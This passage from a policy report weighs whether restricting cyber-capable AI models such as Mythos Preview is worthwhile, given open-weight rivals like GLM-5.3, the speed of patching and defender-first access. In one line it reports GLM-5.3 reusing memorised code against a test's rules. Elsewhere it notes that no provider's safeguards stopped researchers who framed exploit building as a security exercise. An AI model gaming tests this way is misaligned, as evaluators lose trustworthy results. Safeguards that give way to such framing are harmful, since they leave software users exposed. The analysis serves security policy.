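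Results also depend on how much text a tester lets the model process. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks and put open models about 5.7 months behind in offensive security. Lyptus measured the length of task a model could manage, in human working time. For the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex, this rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it process ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million. A tester could easily exaggerate or hide a lag by letting one model process more tokens than another. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

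It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four. Neither change is large enough to justify planning a restriction on the assumption that it will continue.

### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

In the most direct comparison, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against its own model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

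In ExploitBench, one of their tests, a model tries to build complete exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least six successes more than half the time, so the result is not good evidence that Mythos Preview is better at this task.

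Anthropic's second test measured how often a model could take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 did so in 4 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3's result came from 100 randomly chosen tasks, so the two models may have been only two tasks apart. Z.ai had made progress, because its previous model, GLM-5.2, had solved none of these tasks. Two other well-known open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero.

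The ExploitBench totals may hide a difference in how many flaws each model can exploit. In May, Anthropic reported results on 41 known V8 flaws. Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 21 of them, while the only other model to build any managed two, with the help of specially built software. If the September test used ten attempts at each of the same 41 flaws, which would make 410 attempts, GLM-5.3's 50 successes could have come from most of the flaws or from only five that it exploited every time. It would be much less useful to an attacker if it could exploit only those five, even reliably.

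Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had a stake in these tests. But the results also show that a free product nearly matches one of Anthropic's own on some tasks, which a company wouldn't usually want to advertise. CAISI's broadly similar findings give some further reason to believe the results.

GLM-5.3 did less well against the newer Mythos 5, by Z.ai's own account. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai claimed 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. Z.ai must have scored or run the test differently from Anthropic, since GLM-5.3's 50 successes in 410 attempts come to 12 per cent. On a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Nobody had independently verified these results when Z.ai announced them. They suggest that GLM-5.3 caught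 up with the model Anthropic restricted in April, but not with the one it restricted in June.

In June, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would catch up within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The first competitors were faster. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, SC Media reported, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. These are only two companies, and the scores of zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggest that other developers were still behind. The forecast may still prove right for the industry as a whole, but an attacker needs only one suitable model.

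### Finding a flaw, building an exploit, completing an attack

Open models first matched Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which even small open models reproduced most of the flaw analyses Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. This doesn't prove the open models would have found the same flaws unaided in millions of lines of code.

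By 1 July, Sivesind (2026) had reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 performed on a par with Mythos at this kind of work. Part of the evidence was a test by the security company Semgrep, which compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus models rather than Mythos. The test covered one common flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and the best Opus model 37 per cent, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one dataset.

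Other models took longer to match Mythos Preview at building working exploits. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Semgrep's Drew Dennison, whose company had access to Mythos, told SC Media in July that "nothing open-weight is close" at this task. GLM-5.3 came close in August, at least on Anthropic's two tests.

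Long, multi-stage attacks have so far been the hardest to match. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks of this kind at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, The Straits Times reports. No other openly available model had done as well in Irregular's tests. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, though they were not identical to those given to GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 stalled early on AISI's simulated network, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 came close to finishing it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

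AISI isn't sure why models stall. A model may lack the security skill for a particular step, or it may lose track of a plan that takes hours. Z.ai could fix a skill gap with more training on security tasks, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. If the weakness is in planning, open models may catch up only when they improve at long tasks in general.

If a developer restricts "cyber capability" as a whole, others will match different parts of it at different times. By September, withholding Mythos Preview probably no longer kept the ability to find software flaws scarce, but it was much more plausible that closed models were still ahead at carrying out a whole attack.

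### Parity on a test and parity in use

A model that matches another on a benchmark may still be less useful in practice. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and so reached correct answers by breaking the test's rules. Recalling code helps little against a program the model has never seen. AISI's simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones, because they have no defenders watching for intruders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms.

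Some people lack the hardware to run the best open models themselves. Sivesind reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs 744 gigabytes of memory to hold its weights, more than twenty times what a top gaming graphics card has. Tom's Hardware says that running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed also takes enormous computing power. An attacker can rent the machines, but that costs money and leaves a customer record. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year. A person with an ordinary gaming computer may therefore get a capability several months after a company that can afford a server.

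The user's skill also matters. Anthropic's researchers used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to build an exploit from two publicly known flaws. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of the model's time, $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, and only 20 minutes of human attention, but that attention came from professionals who could choose a suitable target and recognise a working result. Good software around the model can supply some of this expertise. In Semgrep's test, GPT-5.5 scored 61 per cent when Semgrep's own program, which doesn't come with a downloaded model, pointed it at the right parts of the code. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent with a simple prompt.

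Lower prices make open models useful to attackers before they match closed models. AISI calculated from the developers' advertised prices that a full run through its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could try DeepSeek's model about 70 times, though that helps only if the model sometimes succeeds.

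An attacker can do without the best model if another route to the capability is good enough for the purpose. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a private model of GLM-5.2's level could already help with many criminal tasks. On his view, serious misuse could begin before any open model matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. In an experiment summarised by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each, which shows that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

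A beginner without suitable hardware may not get the same practical use from other models until after those models match the restricted one on tests. An organised gang that already has skilled people and needs only cheap labour may get it before then.

### Biology

Researchers know much less about the lag in biology. None of the estimates in the table isolates skills relevant to biological weapons, and AISI warns that its security results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. On practical biology questions, gpt-oss and a leading closed model scored nearly the same, which suggests that the lag on written questions was already small in August 2025.

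But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. A person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and can't repeat a failed experiment overnight for a few dollars. The two models' written scores could be almost equal while people using the closed model still did much better in a laboratory. Or neither model might help a beginner enough to matter.

Anthropic has compared models on simulated tasks in intelligence work and weapons development. Open models typically scored between Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class ones, and were often still good enough to cause concern. Those results don't measure the lag in biology, so a developer that restricts biological capabilities has no good basis for assuming the lag of four to seven months measured in computer security.

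### An experiment on real users

A randomised trial with human users could settle much of the dispute about security. An institute that sells no models, such as AISI or CAISI, could recruit people with a few years of security experience and randomly assign each person a restricted model, the best open-weight model, or only the tools that predate both. All three groups would have the same time and money to attack simulated networks with working alarms and defenders who respond. The networks' security flaws would have to be new, so that no model could have learned the answers in training.

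The institute would count how many different targets each group fully compromised and what each success cost, then repeat the trial with beginners and with each major open-weight release. The lag that matters for a restriction is how long it takes people using an open model to do as well as people using the restricted model did when the restriction began. If that takes five months, supporters of release are right that a longer restriction would keep little from attackers. If, after a year, people using the open model still do no better than people using the older tools, defenders have much more time than the benchmark scores suggest.

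## Whether the costs and benefits of withholding shrink together

When a restriction lasts half as long, the harm to the people it excludes and the protection it gives everyone else usually don't both fall by half. The people excluded lose something every month, while repairs to software rarely arrive at an even pace. Learning that rivals are three months away instead of six can therefore change whether a restriction is worthwhile, not only how much is at stake.

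### Halving the time

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that exclusion costs 5 units a month and that protecting a group of defenders before attackers catch up is worth 100 units. The defenders finish at a rate of *m* a year, which means that their average time is 1/*m* years and that they are equally likely to finish in any week if they haven't finished already. Their chance of finishing within a lag of *L* years is

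**1 − e^(−mL)**

With *m* = 4, the average time to finish is three months. The chance of finishing within the lag is 0.86 if the lag is six months and 0.63 if it is three. Halving the lag therefore cuts the cost by 50 per cent but the chance of protection by only about 27 per cent.

Suppose defenders can fix nothing in the first three months, because they have to sign contracts, train staff and connect the model to their systems. After that they work at the same rate as before. Their chance of finishing is 0.63 with a six-month lag and zero with a three-month lag. The table also includes a case in which the chance grows by the same amount every month.

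| How the work goes | Chance of finishing in 6 months | Net value | Chance of finishing in 3 months | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at once, *m* = 4 | 0.86 | +56 | 0.63 | +48 |
| Grows evenly | 0.86 | +56 | 0.43 | +28 |
| Starts after 3 months, then *m* = 4 | 0.63 | +33 | 0 | −15 |

Costs and benefits shrink together only in the middle row. In the top row, the shorter restriction brings more benefit per month of exclusion. In the bottom row, a restriction is worthwhile over six months but does net harm over three, breaking even at about 3.6 months. A developer in that position that learned its rivals were three months away should not restrict the capability unless it could shorten the set-up.

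### The shape of defensive work

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) report that both people and automated tools find new flaws at a rate that falls roughly in proportion to *t*^(−*a*), where *t* is the time spent searching and a larger *a* means a faster decline. They use an *a* of 3 for basic fuzzing and about 0.4 for a crowd of human researchers who pool their findings.

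When the exponent is above one, the tool can find only a limited number of flaws, so running it faster finds the same flaws sooner. When the exponent is below one, the formula sets no limit on how many flaws the tool can find. In three months, the fuzzer would find nearly all the flaws it would find in six, while a crowd with an exponent of 0.4 would find about 66 per cent of its six-month total. Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools which only search faster probably help defenders, while tools that can keep finding new flaws might do more harm than good, because they add to the flaws that attackers can use and defenders have to repair.

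It isn't clear which kind of tool Claude Mythos Preview is. Mozilla used an early version to search Firefox, and The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying afterwards that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". But Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes, while the search with Mythos Preview led to 271. That increase gives some reason for caution, since the number of flaws one model finds is evidently a poor guide to how many the next will find.

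Installing the fixes is slower. In the data that Lohn and Jackson used, which predate current AI, only about half of all machines had patches for half of all flaws after 100 days. They estimated that installing patches five times as fast would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25 per cent, while writing every patch instantly would cut it by only about 13 per cent.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that patching is hardest for organisations such as hospitals and public utilities, where it disrupts services. A published patch also helps attackers locate the flaw it repairs. A hospital may therefore be in more danger during the patch gap, the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines, than before anyone found the flaw. If the restriction ends during that gap, attackers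 get a tool for turning patches into exploits when the hospital is most exposed. A few more weeks of restriction could make a large difference to the hospital, even if they made none to Firefox users whose browsers had updated automatically.

The danger from attackers may also come early. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7 per cent of the flaws in its data had more than one discoverer. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the flaw's original disclosure. If AI tools follow the same pattern, a defender who takes three months to start work will miss much of the period when speed matters most. But these discoveries predate current AI models, which may search for flaws quite differently.

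### A window that rivals cannot shorten

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this work step by step, building on the model of disclosure deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait nine weeks for all users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

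With Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 for either side. Each week after that, an attacker has a 0.26 chance of writing an exploit, while a defender has a 0.31 chance of writing a patch and then a 0.37 chance of testing it successfully. The average wait for each step, in weeks, is one divided by its chance. For a single flaw, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 7.1 weeks on average, and a defender needs about 10.2 weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about 11.7 weeks on average, which puts the defender slightly ahead.

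This explains why, in the simulation, giving everyone a better AI model barely helps. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender's overall losses hardly changed. Giving selected defenders the capability before everyone else (a defender-first window) did better than either releasing the model publicly at once or withholding it from both sides in 80 to 95 per cent of runs, depending on which two AI generations Landolt and colleagues compared.

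In Landolt and colleagues' model, the best window for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks when defenders had one flaw to fix and 24 weeks when they had two. The model handles at most three flaws, while Mythos Preview found thousands, so these lengths aren't much use as a schedule. Landolt and colleagues took the chances of success from a panel of five experts simulated by GPT-5.1, and they had no public data on the cost of delay. They assumed that this cost grows by the same amount every week and tried a range of values. Higher values gave shorter windows.

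The assumption by Landolt and colleagues that matters most for this report's question is that attackers have only the older model until the developer ends the window. A 168-day window that began on 7 April would have ended on 22 September, more than three weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. Landolt and colleagues show how long a head start should last if the developer controls its length, but a developer with close rivals does not control it.

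### Who finds a substitute first

In the preprint *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) drops that assumption. He starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to the capability. He distinguishes between sophisticated attackers (such as states and organised gangs), opportunists (who mostly use whatever is easy to get) and scattered defenders.

In his model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, at a rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. Suppose attackers could steal a model (at a rate of 0.25 a year), copy one through distillation (0.25) or use a rival's release (1.5). Their total rate would be 2, for an average wait of six months. If the developer prevented all theft and distillation, the average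 wait would rise only to eight months.

Commey then asks how long each group can expect to have the capability while the developer restricts it. He gives less weight to later years, using a discount rate ρ, and gets

**λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))**

The share of the discounted future in which a group has the capability rises with λ, the rate at which the group finds substitutes. A restriction therefore gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In Commey's main example, the rate is 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait on average about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With his discount rate of 0.35, attackers have the capability for about 73 per cent of the discounted future and defenders for 67 per cent.

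Attackers may often adopt AI faster than defenders. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that they have direct financial and strategic incentives and face fewer barriers. For example, a criminal can use a stolen model, while a hospital has to worry about the law. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, favours open models and argues that restrictions may at best delay determined hackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. IAPS shares much of this worry but wants developers to give defenders better access than attackers. Commey's result is compatible with both positions, because it concerns who has access, not whether a release would do more good than harm.

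He also calculates what an immediate release would add to each group's expected capability at a later time *t*:

**q × e^(−λt)**

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute at time *t*. The same formula measures how much usefulness a restriction withholds from the group, which is a benefit if the group is attackers and a cost if it is defenders. Both shrink over time, but at the same rate only if λ is the same for both groups. With Commey's example rates and a model equally useful to both groups (*q* = 1), a restriction withholds 0.39 from sophisticated attackers and 0.50 from defenders after one year. After three years it withholds only 0.06 from attackers and twice as much, 0.12, from defenders.

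Release can also help attackers more than defenders. Suppose that defenders find substitutes quickly, at a rate of 1.5, and attackers slowly, at 0.2. After one year, release adds 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability and only 0.22 to the defenders'. Attackers can gain more even if they find substitutes faster than defenders, provided the model is useful enough to them. With rates of 2 for attackers and 0.5 for defenders, and a model five times as useful for attack as for defense, release adds 0.68 for attackers and 0.61 for defenders after one year.

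Opportunists strengthen the case against release because they have no other route to the capability. Their λ is close to zero, so a release adds almost the full value of *q*. In the main example, an opportunist would gain about twice as much as a defender. The total harm depends on how many opportunists there are and how much damage each can do. Commey finds that controlled access is better than open release, no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, if opportunists' misuse is severe enough or if copies that nobody can recall cause enough lasting harm.

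GLM-5.3 doesn't fit this model well, because Commey assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently and that a substitute is equally likely to turn up in any month. An open-weight release reaches both groups on the same day, and people may expect it. After that, λ matters less than how quickly each group can turn a download into a working attack or defence. Commey tests a version of this by delaying each group's effective use of a released model. With the other values from his main example unchanged, immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only when defenders start using the model effectively before sophisticated attackers do.

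### The chance of a head start

For a defender-first window to give real protection, defenders have to deploy it before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey writes μ for the rate at which selected defenders finish, λ for the attackers' rate and τ for the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

**μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed, and the second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. With μ = 4, λ = 2 and τ = 0.5, the chance that defenders finish first and within the window is 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.63. If defenders finish at a rate of 1 instead, the chance falls to 0.26.

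| Defenders' rate, μ | Attackers' rate, λ | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 months | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 months | 0.52 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 months | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 0.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 months | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 months | 0.11 |

Halving the window from six months to three reduces fast defenders' chance by less than a fifth. Slow defenders gain more from doubling their rate from 1 to 2, which raises their chance from 0.26 to 0.43, than from doubling the window, which raises it only to 0.32. The bottom row is Commey's own example of a window that looks long but achieves very little. Even if it never closed, the chance would be only one in nine.

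In the third row, the benefits shrink while the costs stay the same. Attackers find substitutes twice as fast as in the first row, so the chance of a head start drops from 0.63 to 0.49. If the developer still restricts access for six months, a small firm that can't find a substitute is excluded for just as long.

These calculations assume that defenders begin work on the first day. If the defenders in the first row needed three months to set up, their chance would fall from 0.63 to 0.31, and with a three-month window they would have no chance. Defenders with a rate of 4 would have a 0.86 chance of finishing before a substitute that was certain to arrive after exactly six months. If the substitute instead arrives at random, after six months on average, their chance is 0.67 even if the window never closes, because the substitute sometimes arrives in the first few weeks.

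A rate of 2 per year for attackers is reasonable if their wait matches the measured gap between closed and open models. AISI estimates that gap at four to seven months for security skills, which would mean rates between about 1.7 and 3. Commey's main example, with an average wait of over a year, would then be too slow. He warns against equating attackers' wait with the gap, because an attacker might steal a model before any open release or need months after the release to make use of it.

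### Four policies compared

To compare four whole policies, Commey also counts the benefits of wide access, misuse by opportunists, and the lasting harm of copies that nobody can recall. The policies are controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. He assumes the safeguards still deter many opportunists, even though sophisticated users can remove them.

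In his main example, a window of 1.72 years comes out best, slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights. He doesn't recommend that length, which is close to the two-year limit he set. Although it is longer than attackers take on average to find a substitute, a window that long can come out ahead because it continues to hold back opportunists and postpone the harm from copies in circulation after the head start has gone.

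Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

These percentages depend on the range Commey chose for each input, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. He chose the ranges to show how the policies compare, without estimating how likely any value is. Controlled access won in 7.7 per cent of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3 per cent when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent. Of the defender-first window's 642 wins, 118 were by a margin too small to matter.

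The comparison is more useful for showing which inputs change the answer. Controlled access was best in 25.3 per cent of cases in the quarter where attackers found substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9 per cent in the quarter where they found them fastest. It was best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. Within Commey's ranges, then, how much harm opportunists would do matters more than how soon sophisticated attackers will catch up. A developer that justifies a release only by pointing to a rival's progress has not accounted for the harm opportunists would do.

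Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute. Restricting another model doesn't reduce that state's capability, but it may take a useful tool away from defenders. The restriction is then worthwhile only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

### What outlasts the restriction

Some costs of exclusion continue after the restriction ends, which the opening calculation leaves out. A security firm that has Mythos Preview for three months may use it to win a five-year contract, and its competitors don't get that customer back when they can download GLM-5.3. (How much such an advantage matters morally is a question for theories of equality.) Commey notes that controlled access protects the developer's subscription income, its data about users and its customers' dependence on it, even if the restriction creates no useful head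 start.

Countries can become dependent too. In May 2026, Wired-Gov asked in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* how the UK could limit its strategic dependence while staying capable in cyber defence. If a British agency builds its defences around an American model because nothing else is available, it may struggle to switch when alternatives appear.

Trust can also take longer to recover than access. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June after the US government's order. When it came back, they knew they could lose it again without warning, and some may have decided to keep another supplier.

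Setting up a vetting system takes a lot of work, even if the developer uses it only briefly. Much of the work that IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* recommends, such as assessing the model and choosing defenders, comes before any defender gets access.

Fixed costs cancel a larger share of the value of a short restriction than of a long one. For the defenders in the opening table who start at once, a fixed cost of 20 units for vetting and lasting commercial effects lowers the net value of a six-month restriction from 56 to 36. It lowers the net value of a one-month restriction, which gives them a 0.28 chance of finishing, from 23 to 3. The developer can spread the vetting costs over several restrictions, as Anthropic has done by keeping restricted access through four models. But a company that has already paid for a vetting system may be quicker to restrict the next model.

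Some benefits last as well. Mozilla's 271 repairs still protect Firefox users now that attackers can download GLM-5.3. Mozilla made them quickly. Wired-Gov was already discussing the flaws on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the model. A much shorter restriction would have given Firefox most of this benefit. However, Mozilla is describing its own success with a partner's product, and Wired-Gov points out that nobody had disclosed how serious the flaws were.

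The protection that lasting repairs give depends on how many flaws remain. If a model like Mythos Preview could find 300 flaws in a browser, repairing 271 would leave 29 for an attacker with an equally good model. If it could find 3,000, the same repairs would leave 2,729. New code also brings new flaws, which repairs made in April cannot prevent.

A repair counts as a benefit of the restriction only if it reaches users before attackers would otherwise have exploited the flaw. Mozilla might have found the same 271 flaws after an open release in April, but the restriction let it look for them before everyone else could.

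### What needs measuring

Commey identifies six quantities that his model needs and nobody has measured:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defenders take to get one they can legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders take to turn access into protection that works and is in place;
- how many attackers could act only after an easy public release, and how much harm they would do;
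- how much extra defensive work wider access would produce, and how cheaply each side can turn the capability into attack or protection;
- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems.

An average would not be enough for the third of these. Two groups of defenders could both average six months even if one makes steady progress from the first week and the other spends the first five months on contracts and approvals. A three-month restriction would protect many in the first group and nobody in the second.

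Developers could collect much of this evidence during a restriction. For each partner, they could record when it received access, when it made its first repair, and when that repair had reached half, and then nine-tenths, of the affected machines. They could also ask the firms they turned away which alternatives those firms used, and check a year later whether they had lost customers to competitors that had access. Such a survey would cover the lasting commercial costs, which are missing from Commey's list.

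## Whether defenders use the time

The members of Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them. On 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic reported that it and roughly 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

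Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 its partners had fixed in total. It argued that publishing details before most users had installed the repairs would endanger them. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the programme's main result. The record is much more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself.

### From a finding to a repair

Anthropic ran its models on more than 1,000 open-source projects and hired six outside security firms to check the findings. Confirmed flaws then go to the people who maintain the code. The table gives Anthropic's counts for flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a security site, quoted the May figures for reports and patches. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

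| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23, so the backlog tripled. When Glasswing was nearly five months old, at about the time anyone could first download GLM-5.3, Anthropic claimed 421 fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 of them in Anthropic's own public ledger of findings. (Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities.)

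Backlogs formed at every stage. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers, and Anthropic blames a lack of capacity for the delay in reporting others. It sent another 3,225 to maintainers without outside review, so some of those may be false alarms.

The maintainers, many of them volunteers, had to write the fixes. In May, several told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

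Some reports did not deserve two weeks. Garrity recounts that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Some of the backlog therefore consists of flaws that maintainers consider minor.

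In June, the security writer Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it. The ledger partly addresses the second complaint by listing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that when Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them.

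Companies that repaired their own code did far better. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The AI search found 271 of them, including 180 of high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits better ways of directing the models and filtering out their mistakes.

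Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers patched by November. The customers used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. Anthropic didn't say how serious the flaws were, but the comparison suggests that paid staff and control of the code can matter more than having the strongest model.

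Nobody has published figures for how many users installed the Glasswing patches, and Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not measure this. Installing security patches is also becoming more work. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft released more than 1,400 security patches in a single batch in October, after nearly 1,000 in September, and administrators had to test and deploy them all. Microsoft credits AI-driven bug hunting for the increase.

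### Who was let in

Besides the companies already mentioned, the launch partners included Cisco, Google, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects (Daily Security Review, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*, 2026). Many of the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic invited in June were suppliers whose code other organisations and governments depend on. Every invited organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

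Anthropic chose these partners based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. A regional bank or a town council would rarely qualify, so it had to rely on fixes to the products it shared with larger organisations.

Governments outside the initial group were in a similar position. In May, Anthropic said it would work with the US and allied governments to choose more partners. The June group still left out most countries, and Anthropic put off a much wider expansion until later.

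By June many partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches, while volunteer maintainers outside the programme were sent the flaws it found and had to fix them without it. Anthropic funded some help for maintainers through a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project. In October Anthropic opened one of its new tiers to maintainers, and OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak for organisations with few security resources, as MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports. By then GLM-5.3 had been available to download for more than a month.

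### When a fix helps the attacker

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published patch during the patch gap, the period before users have installed the patch. Exploiting this gap used to require scarce expertise or access to a restricted model.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could now build attacks on Firefox using only the information that was public when each version came out. Each attack had to read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened a web page, and the model had up to 48 hours to build it. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

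The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for the attacks, so a beginner starting from nothing could not expect to succeed for $1,000. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the researchers, although they had described the task as a security exercise.

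The experiment measured more than the patch gap, because the published fixes were not enough to attack the most recent versions. Those attacks also relied on a second flaw that nobody had disclosed. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and they expect the repair to make similar attacks harder.

They also spent about $100,000 trying to break into Google's Chrome and failed. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

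Mozilla also changed its procedures, announcing on 29 October that it would stagger some fixes to different layers of the browser's defences so that attackers have fewer clues at any one time, according to Thomas in *Firefox*. It already withheld some of the tests that accompany a fix until users had the update. Firefox and Chrome now ship weekly updates, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough when an attack takes less than two days to build.

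Publishing fixes complicates the case for delay. If defenders use a head start to make thousands of repairs, each published fix can help attackers target users who haven't installed it. Mozilla used its early access about as well as anyone could, and an open-weight model still broke into six later versions of its browser. Keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship would help, but open-source projects normally develop in public so that outsiders can check their changes.

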